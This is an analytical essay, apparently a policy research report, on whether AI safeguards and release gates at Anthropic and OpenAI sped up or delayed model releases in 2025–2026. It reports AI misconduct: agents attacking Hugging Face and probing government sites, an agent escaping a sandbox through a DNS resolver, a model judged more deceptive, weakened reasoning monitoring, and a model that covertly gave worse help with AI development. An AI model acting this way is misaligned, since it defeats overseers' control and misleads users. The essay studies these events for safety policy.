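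Anthropic was able to release the model earlier mainly by making it less useful, not less safe. A crude classifier can stop as much misuse as a precise one if it blocks with a wider margin. As a result, biologists and security professionals got a weaker model for much of their work. Safety could suffer later if Anthropic narrows the blocking to please these users before its classifiers are accurate enough.

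On average, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. This figure is a better measure of inconvenience than of safety. For example, if one session in 10,000 were dangerous and 5% of sessions triggered a classifier, at most one flagged session in 500 would be dangerous. The rate also varies widely between users, since a biologist would encounter the fallback far more often than an accountant.

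The results of attacks on the safeguards are more informative. Anthropic's bug bounty, which paid outsiders to find weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The outside testing organisations it hired hadn't found one for long, multi-step tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Hours of testing are a poor measure by themselves because skill matters so much, and the institute had needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

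### Did the safeguards decide the date?

Anthropic's staff have said fairly directly that safeguards let the company release a model it would otherwise have held back. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management, as saying that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A company has little reason to do that unless the safeguards are delaying the launch or could make it miss a planned date.

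Anthropic also had commercial reasons to launch. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, and it benefits from the story that its models are too powerful to sell without careful safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, mentions observers who suspected a marketing effort, though it presents the split between a restricted and a public version as reasonable.

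Marketing is a less convincing explanation for the four months of waiting, because the delay hurt Anthropic's competitive position. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, also reports that by then Anthropic considered a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Amodei was defending his company against a critic, so he had reason to stress the sacrifice, but his account matches the public sequence of limited release, new safeguards and general release.

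### Nineteen days offline

Fable 5 was available for three days before Anthropic withdrew it. On June 12, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

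Anthropic concluded that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several weaker public models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI, the US government's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

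Anthropic does not say the new classifier was a condition for lifting the controls, but the classifier probably helped get them lifted. If so, the company twice made the model available to the public sooner by accepting more false alarms, first at launch and then to end the suspension. Launching sooner gained the company little, since the public could use Fable 5 on only about three of its first 22 days.

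Other changes went beyond the classifier. Anthropic promised government testers wider early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale covers:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
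- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

A scale like this could prevent another long suspension over a minor flaw. It could also make a serious flaw harder to play down, if someone other than the developer does the scoring.

At least one restriction on Fable 5 wasn't aimed at criminal misuse. At launch, the model deliberately gave worse help with building advanced AI, without telling the user. After angry protests from developers and researchers, Anthropic switched to openly refusing these requests or visibly passing them to a weaker model. The Batch objected that this still limits people who might build competing products. A restriction can protect a company's lead as well as the public, so the number of blocked requests isn't a measure of safety.

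### Release gates and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had released a model a year earlier under a formal policy that set conditions for release. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, linked dangerous capabilities to sets of required safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction needed ASL-3 protections before release. These include classifiers, jailbreak testing, controlled exemptions for trusted users, and security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

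Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, as a precaution. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but it couldn't rule this out. Announcing a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the need to meet ASL-3 had been a "forcing function" that pushed the company to develop better classifiers.

On this account, the developer built the safeguards because of the gate, and they allowed it to release the model. Unlike with Mythos, there was no long public wait, so outsiders can't tell whether the developer held the launch until the safeguards were ready or engineers finished them to meet a launch date.

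Anthropic also relaxed its policy eight days before the launch. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that the threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. That may well be right, but the launch date alone doesn't show whether a developer met its release requirements by improving the safeguards or by relaxing the requirements.

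Other companies' release conditions also leave room for judgement. The table uses policies that METR compared in December 2025, and some have changed since.

| Developer | Condition for release | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | ASL-3 safeguards for a model that needs them | Quicker interim measures can stand in if they give the same assurance |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe risks from a "High" model | Leadership can accept the remaining risk |
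| Google DeepMind | Mitigations that bring severe risk down to an appropriate level | Security can count as adequate if it matches that of similar models |
| xAI | Fewer than 1 in 20 answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK | A model that was dishonest 49% of the time on MASK would pass |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave "downgrading to a less-capable model in a particular domain" as an example of an interim measure. That measure later became the main design of Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model, which falls back to Opus 4.8.

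### Do the gates bind?

No written threshold seems to have forced Anthropic to hold back Mythos. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, sets capability thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research. It has no threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, which was Anthropic's main worry about Mythos. The company's leaders apparently chose to wait, which is to their credit, but they could have chosen to release the model.

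Version 3.0 had just removed the strongest rule in the policy. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The new version took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day that Anthropic's staff reportedly began using Mythos. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Mythos, and its reasons are about competition and about levels of safety that it doubts any company could reach alone:

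- If careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose influence.
- Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- The strictest requirements may be impossible for one company to meet. A report from the research organisation RAND describes security that could stop top-priority operations by the most capable states as "currently not possible".
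- Governments have been slow to act and have put more weight on competitiveness.

One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose writer takes significant responsibility for the change, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. The post also acknowledges that Anthropic had let people think the policy was more binding than it was.

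Some conditional promises remain. Anthropic will delay its highly capable models until it can make a strong safety case for them if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case. In the first case, it can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company makes these judgements itself, often with little information about rivals. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. It did so in November, when it paused general releases of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

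Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

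OpenAI presents the clause as a response to changes in the field. The reasoning seems to be that withholding a dangerous ability prevents less harm once it is available elsewhere. That can be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, concluded that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment". The requirement to announce any adjustment is a useful protection because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its standard.

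OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards. This requirement was first tested in 2026. By August 18, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and was already rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI confirmed this on September 1 and launched the model two days later, describing it as the likely beginning of artificial general intelligence (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

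Two days is too short to build safeguards, so OpenAI must have prepared them earlier. This could be a gate working as intended, with OpenAI foreseeing the danger and preparing for it. But one of its protections was expanded monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and Astra's system card reported a substantial decline in how well such monitoring works, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

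Better safeguards don't speed up releases at a company that would rewrite its release rules rather than miss a launch date. They can save the most time for the developer with the strictest rules, so an early release after safety progress is weak evidence of carelessness.

### Did human feedback start the race?

An older argument holds that safety research helped start the race between AI companies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, wanted to train systems on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short clips and asked which was better. The program learned to predict people's choices, then used the predictions as its reward. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot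 learned to do a backflip.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. Earlier models could write fluently but often didn't do what the user wanted. Millions of people found ChatGPT pleasant enough to use, and its success brought in money and pushed competitors to release chatbots. On this argument, a technique meant to make AI safer sped up the arrival of dangerous AI.

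Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF wasn't very important commercially at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples written by people works nearly as well. He expected RLHF to become more valuable as models improved, but thought other people would then have developed it anyway. Avoiding it might have slowed progress for a while by hiding what models could do, but would have risked faster and more abrupt change once people found out. He also thought researchers needed a simple method like RLHF working in practice before they could study harder alignment problems.

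The 2022 experiments partly support his argument. Models trained only on examples written by people did better than plain GPT-3, though not as well as models also trained on human feedback. Someone would probably have built a popular chatbot without RLHF, perhaps some months later and with more embarrassing failures. His point about abrupt change is harder to assess, because nobody knows how long companies would have kept underestimating their models. RLHF probably did bring the race forward, but by much less than ChatGPT's success suggests.

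RLHF made models more useful to almost everyone, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it whatever they thought about safety. Classifiers like Fable 5's make a model less useful, and a company accepts them because they allow it to sell the model's remaining capabilities. Developers' reasons for adopting RLHF are therefore weak evidence of how they will respond to a safeguard that only blocks misuse.

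Competitors may respond to a release even when its safeguards work perfectly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If Fable 5's launch led a rival to rush out a model with weaker protections, some of the harm indirectly caused by Anthropic's safeguards would appear in the rival's misuse figures.

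### Was the safety gain kept or spent?

On one reading of the Fable 5 release, the safeguards worked as intended by making it acceptable to give people a very useful model. On another, Anthropic offset the safety gain by exposing the public to a model it had previously considered too dangerous to release.

Both descriptions can be true because they use different comparisons. Suppose Opus 4.8's help to criminals causes 1 unit of harm a year, and unrestricted help from a Mythos-class model would cause 10. Fable 5's classifiers send the harmful requests they catch to Opus 4.8, which handles them as it did before. The stronger model helps with any they miss.

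| Harmful requests caught | Harm from requests sent to Opus 4.8 | Harm from requests missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.1 | 1.09 |

Releasing a model with classifiers that catch 99% of harmful requests causes about nine-tenths less harm than releasing it unguarded, but still 9% more than keeping it private. If the classifiers catch only 90%, releasing the model nearly doubles the harm compared with keeping it private. Real attackers also try again after a failure, so the share of attackers a classifier stops can be much lower than the share of requests it catches.

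In this example, keeping the model private wouldn't have made anyone safer than they were in May. The new classifiers would have been a pure safety gain only if Anthropic had put them on the models it was already selling. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 was more resistant to jailbreaks than earlier public models, and Opus 4.6, still one of the company's flagships in February, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. A full account of offsetting would need to include how much safer the same work could have made those older models.

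The classifiers also don't address some of the new risks. Fable 5 can work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model, so people are likely to trust it with bigger jobs. Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, but the same rate can lead to more damage when a model is more capable and has access to more systems.

On cyber misuse, the evidence so far leans towards the safeguards having kept most of the gain. The government's testers thought they were strong, and by June 30 nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That evidence is mostly about resistance to attack, though, and it covers a period when the model was offline most of the time. Evidence on actual harm after release would be more convincing:

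- **Serious incidents traced to each model.** Anthropic could report how many successful attacks involved Fable 5 and how many involved Opus 4.8, adjusted for how much people used each.
- **What the attacker gained.** If attackers used Fable 5 only for things that weaker public models do equally well, the release added little harm. Anthropic made this comparison for the bypass in June and could do the same for real incidents.
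- **What the classifiers missed.** Reviewers would need to check a random sample of the requests that got through, because a count of blocked requests can't reveal the failures. Anthropic now keeps data from Mythos-class models for 30 days to help it detect misuse, which would make such checks possible.
- **How long jailbreaks stay open.** A flaw that Anthropic fixes within hours does much less damage than one that criminals share for weeks.

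A rise in cyberattacks after June wouldn't be conclusive by itself, since attackers could be using other models, such as GLM-5.3. Comparing tasks that Fable 5's classifiers cover with similar tasks that they don't cover would be more useful, especially if the comparison included customers of other developers.

Little of this is public. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes new patterns of misuse over the past year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, including state media outlets that used Claude to run networks of fake accounts. Amodei has said that the company saw and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. These reports confirm that people try to misuse Claude, but they cover many months and several models. A blocked attempt could also mean either that the safeguards work well or that a more capable model attracts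 more attackers.

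## When have safety concerns slowed releases down?

OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training or releases on safety grounds several times in 2026. The delays of known length lasted from two weeks to about four months, and the longest was Anthropic's hold on its Mythos-class models. These cases show that safety concerns can slow a developer down, but in most of them the developer planned to go ahead once its safeguards were good enough. We would also expect this if safeguards make faster releases possible.

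The table lists the other delays that developers chose for themselves. In each case the main evidence is the company's own word.

| Developer and date | What it delayed | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2025 | General release of an open-weight model | About 3 weeks | More safety tests |
| OpenAI, late July 2026 | Training of its most advanced models | 2 weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
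| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and running of its most capable models | No end date given; probably two months at most | An agent's escape from a sandbox |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | The model fell short in alignment tests |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Classifiers not good enough for more capable models |
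| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While testing continued | More tests and stronger monitoring |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least 6 weeks | Security of the weights, and alignment |
| Anthropic, November 2026 onwards | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days | To limit how fast AI improves itself |

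### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI discovered on July 20, 2026 that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It then stopped training for two weeks while it improved its security and monitoring, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. On September 20, an agent escaped again during an information-search test. It wasn't supposed to have internet access, but it used a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use, to send questions to a public chatbot.

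OpenAI announced the second pause five days later. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and after attacking its own system to look for others. It gave no end date, but it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it was probably running its best models again within two months.

OpenAI was under pressure when it decided to pause training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI added that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

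OpenAI lost training time in both pauses, which is evidence against the idea that safeguards only speed things up. The July pause may also be an example of offsetting. OpenAI restarted with new controls, and about six weeks later an agent found a way around them. If OpenAI restarted sooner because it trusted those controls, the earlier restart offset some of the safety they added. But it might have restarted after two weeks whatever controls it had built, in which case they simply made training safer.

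OpenAI has since tightened its rules. In September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would set a condition on training as well as on release. By November, it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

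### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was also more deceptive.

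This is probably the strongest case of safety concerns stopping a release. The release had a target month, the model had a specific fault, and OpenAI gave up a version it had expected to sell. The length of the delay is harder to determine. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers may have waited between a few days and two months longer for a new flagship.

In November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Its launch dates give this some support. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the longest gap between numbered versions was 56 days. The later waits for a public release were all at least that long: 77 days for GPT-5.6, 56 for GPT-6 Astra and at least 59 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But this is only six gaps, and the US government was partly responsible for the 77-day wait.

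### What has Anthropic delayed?

In an essay on November 30, Dario Amodei announced several measures, including a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the company has given no launch date for the model. Some of the coverage confused the measures with one another. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for instance, incorrectly describes a six-week delay to a model's public release.

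The pause on general releases is a separate measure. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and that this had delayed some launches. He didn't name the models. They can't include Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on November 9, or the older Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, because all of these are still available. They are also unlikely to include the model whose pretraining starts in January, since it doesn't exist yet. Amodei said the classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models, so the pause most likely covers models stronger than Fable 5.2 that Anthropic has already trained or nearly finished training.

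Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This delay would not show up in launch dates.

The release pause is too recent to see in Anthropic's launch record. The company released Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October and the two 5.2 models in November. By December 1, 22 days had passed since the last launch, less than the 29-day average gap between its flagship releases earlier in the year.

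### How much will Anthropic's measures slow it down?

The Associated Press reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's own pace. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been growing about 1.9 times as fast as before, so even if all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, the average rate that year would still be about 1.7 times the old one.

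Rojas reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. But Amodei has also said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better successors. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, would like legislation to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's trial is at most a quarter as long. If the company would have spent two weeks testing a model before giving it to researchers anyway, the rule adds no delay.

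Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months. Most come from the teams that train and run its models. Taking people off those teams should slow the development of new models, but the safeguards they build could bring releases forward. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff in the same way in the month before Fable 5's launch, and this led to the model's release.

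### Two cases from 2025

Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's safety team raised an alarm days before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The model still came out that month, so any delay lasted only days. The case is better evidence that safety staff could object late than that they could hold up a launch for long.

OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model, which it couldn't withdraw or add safeguards to once people had downloaded it. On July 11, 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company had planned to release the model the following week but needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. It came out on August 5, about three weeks late.

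Before the release, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still didn't reach the "High" threshold. Critics had accused the company that spring of neglecting this kind of fine-tuning test. OpenAI seems to have ended the delay once it was satisfied with the results.

OpenAI had already postponed the same model once, in June, and Altman attributed that delay to an unexpected research result. Outsiders could tell which postponement was about safety only from his explanations.

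### Delays that governments asked for

In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Altman told staff on June 24 that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls this request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. It came out of talks with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. General release followed 15 days after Altman's message, on July 9. OpenAI's original date for general release isn't public, so the delay could have been shorter or longer than 15 days.

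The export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days that June belong in the same group. Neither case is strong evidence of what developers choose to do, because OpenAI accepted a request it could hardly ignore and Anthropic had to comply with the controls. Counting these delays as voluntary restraint would make the companies look more cautious than they were.

Government pressure has gone in both directions. Condon reports that in September, while OpenAI's training was paused, President Trump told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". Developers had little reason that month to expect the government to make their rivals slow down too.

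### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei has explained the reasoning behind Anthropic's measures in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is his worry that a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

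His main argument is that developers could use the time to work on alignment. When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers couldn't learn much about those dangers by studying them. Current models are capable enough for that research. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of that time, which is one reason he wants other companies and governments to act together.

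In the second essay, Amodei writes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development. Johnson reports that Amodei offers two ways to control that overall pace. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and release of new models until their safeguards catch up. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

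These two methods would affect offsetting very differently. A limit on computing power slows a company by the same amount however good its safeguards are, but if the law blocks new models until their safeguards are ready, a company that finishes its safeguards early can release early. Amodei prefers the second method, which would make it policy that faster safety work allows earlier releases. That could still leave the public much safer than having no rule, because the company couldn't release the model at all without the safeguards.

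OpenAI's leaders took a similar position on the same day. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

### Are the delays as costly as the companies say?

Outsiders rarely know the date a company was working towards. Only three of the delays in the table came with a stated original date: the open-weight model, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pretraining run. Even a stated date can be tentative. A pretraining run can also be delayed because chips, data or code aren't ready, and a company in that position might prefer to give safety as the reason. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but the change of date alone doesn't rule it out.

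The reasons for a delay can also be hard to check. Amodei said no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. Nolan reports that, the weekend before, rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown or mistaken.

Companies also get credit for announcing delays. OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show restraint. Anthropic announced its measures 11 days after its stock market debut, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day. A single day's share price can move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a serious loss. Unannounced delays are missing from the record, and they could include the most damaging ones.

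The companies reply that they have given up revenue and some of their lead. Lotz reports that both have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Amodei argued this most fully in October, answering Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had accused Anthropic of simply wanting to win the race to superintelligence. Calvin's nine charges included huge deals for computing power, quiet changes to safety commitments, and letting Claude take over 26% of the company's research and development tasks, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange. Calvin added that if OpenAI had done the same things, Anthropic's staff would have treated them as proof of recklessness.

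Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had lost the company money or time. They included holding back Mythos and, as Constantin reports, turning away customers controlled by the People's Republic of China. Both lists can be accurate, since Anthropic can give up money or time for safety and still do everything else it can to stay ahead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes roughly this view. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. He also questions the strategy behind the essays, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and gets its competitors to copy them. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't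 think spreading them justifies speeding up the race. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can have this influence from second place too.

Amodei responds that a company has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that rivals then take more interest in those practices. That seems plausible for recruitment, but it is much less certain that such influence would persuade a competitor to delay a major model, because the competitor would lose far more.

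Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, has a more practical objection. He told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls, which the extra time should have produced. Anthropic's later measures partly address his first point, since the 14-day wait is at least a stated rule. But a developer can still drop a voluntary rule when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

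Other critics want Anthropic to abandon its plan, and doubt that any of this, including a six-week delay, is enough. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of its market debut to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

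### When would a delay count against the hypothesis?

Safety-funded acceleration can include delays, because a developer with a release gate waits until the safeguards are ready.

GPT-6 Astra followed this pattern closely. OpenAI said in August 2026 that early signs of the model's dangerous cyber abilities were one of two developments behind its decision to slow down. It confirmed those abilities on September 1 and launched the model, with stronger safeguards, two days later. The Mythos hold ended in a similar way. Anthropic's current pause on general releases will also end this way if the company launches the waiting models as soon as the new classifiers work.

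Timing could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a developer finishes its safeguards on March 1. If it launches on March 3, the safeguards probably set the date. If it waits until May to watch how a limited release goes, or to give outside testers longer, it has used some of the safety gain to reduce risk rather than to release sooner. None of the delays in the table clearly continued after the developer thought its safeguards were good enough, but some may have, since outsiders seldom know when the developer reached that point.

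A developer could also abandon a model that new safeguards would have made acceptable to release. GPT-6.1 Astra might be an example, but OpenAI may equally have decided that fixing the next version was quicker.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is the best counterexample so far, because better safeguards don't shorten it. The wait is brief and applies to research inside the company, so its effect on release dates will be small and indirect. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be a much stronger counterexample, particularly if Anthropic kept to it while a competitor was catching up.

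## What else could explain faster releases and shorter testing?

Competition, AI help with research, cheaper ways to improve models, and commercial pressure could each have sped up releases or shortened tests without any contribution from safeguards. Cheaper improvement fits the timing best, because releases clearly sped up between 2024 and 2025, when developers were starting to get several products out of each large model and before AI agents did much of the developers' research.

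### Competition

A developer that expects a rival to launch soon may cut a week of testing to avoid losing customers. Segreto claims that a company that slows its releases loses model-access sales to competitors within a quarter, though he gives no sales figures. Insiders told the Financial Times that competition was the reason for OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025. Anthropic has commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to Nathan Calvin's list of charges against the company, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. These accounts suggest that people at the companies feel competitive pressure, but they include no example of a launch brought forward because of it.

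If developers time their launches to match or beat a rival's, the dates should cluster. Zero Shot Press' self-published book *The November Revolution* emphasises a 24-day period in late 2025 in which four organisations advanced the frontier. But by early 2026 the seven developers that Segreto tracks were together releasing a flagship every 8 days, so three releases in 24 days was normal.

Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, February 5, 2026. Between the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and the general release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, Anthropic released five top-tier models, two of them within a week of a numbered OpenAI release. If Anthropic had chosen its dates at random, we would expect 1.6 of the five to fall that close. Random dates would also produce at least one same-day launch about 12% of the time. The companies may still be reacting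 to each other over months, which this comparison can't detect.

If competition explains the faster releases, developers with weak safeguards should have sped up as much as those with strong ones, but that hasn't clearly happened. Anthropic and OpenAI sped up, while DeepSeek kept a steady pace and different counts give different results for Google. This weakens the simplest version of the explanation, but some developers may face more competitive pressure than others. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so it has fewer sales to lose by waiting. Also, no company can answer a rival's launch without a good model nearly ready.

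### AI that helps to build AI

Ethan Mollick remarked that only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up. To explain why, he argued that if AI can improve AI even slightly, developers with that ability should release models and products faster. According to SwiftAlerts, Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write training and testing code for the next Claude, so each model can shorten the work on its successor.

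OpenAI's figures show that agents have become much more useful for this work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increases may not be due only to better models.

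Anthropic similarly writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves.

But a large increase in code output can come with a much smaller gain in research, according to Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion. For example, if a researcher spends half the day coding and an agent takes over all the coding, the researcher can get at most twice as much done.

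Cotra works through the same problem in reverse, starting from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled:

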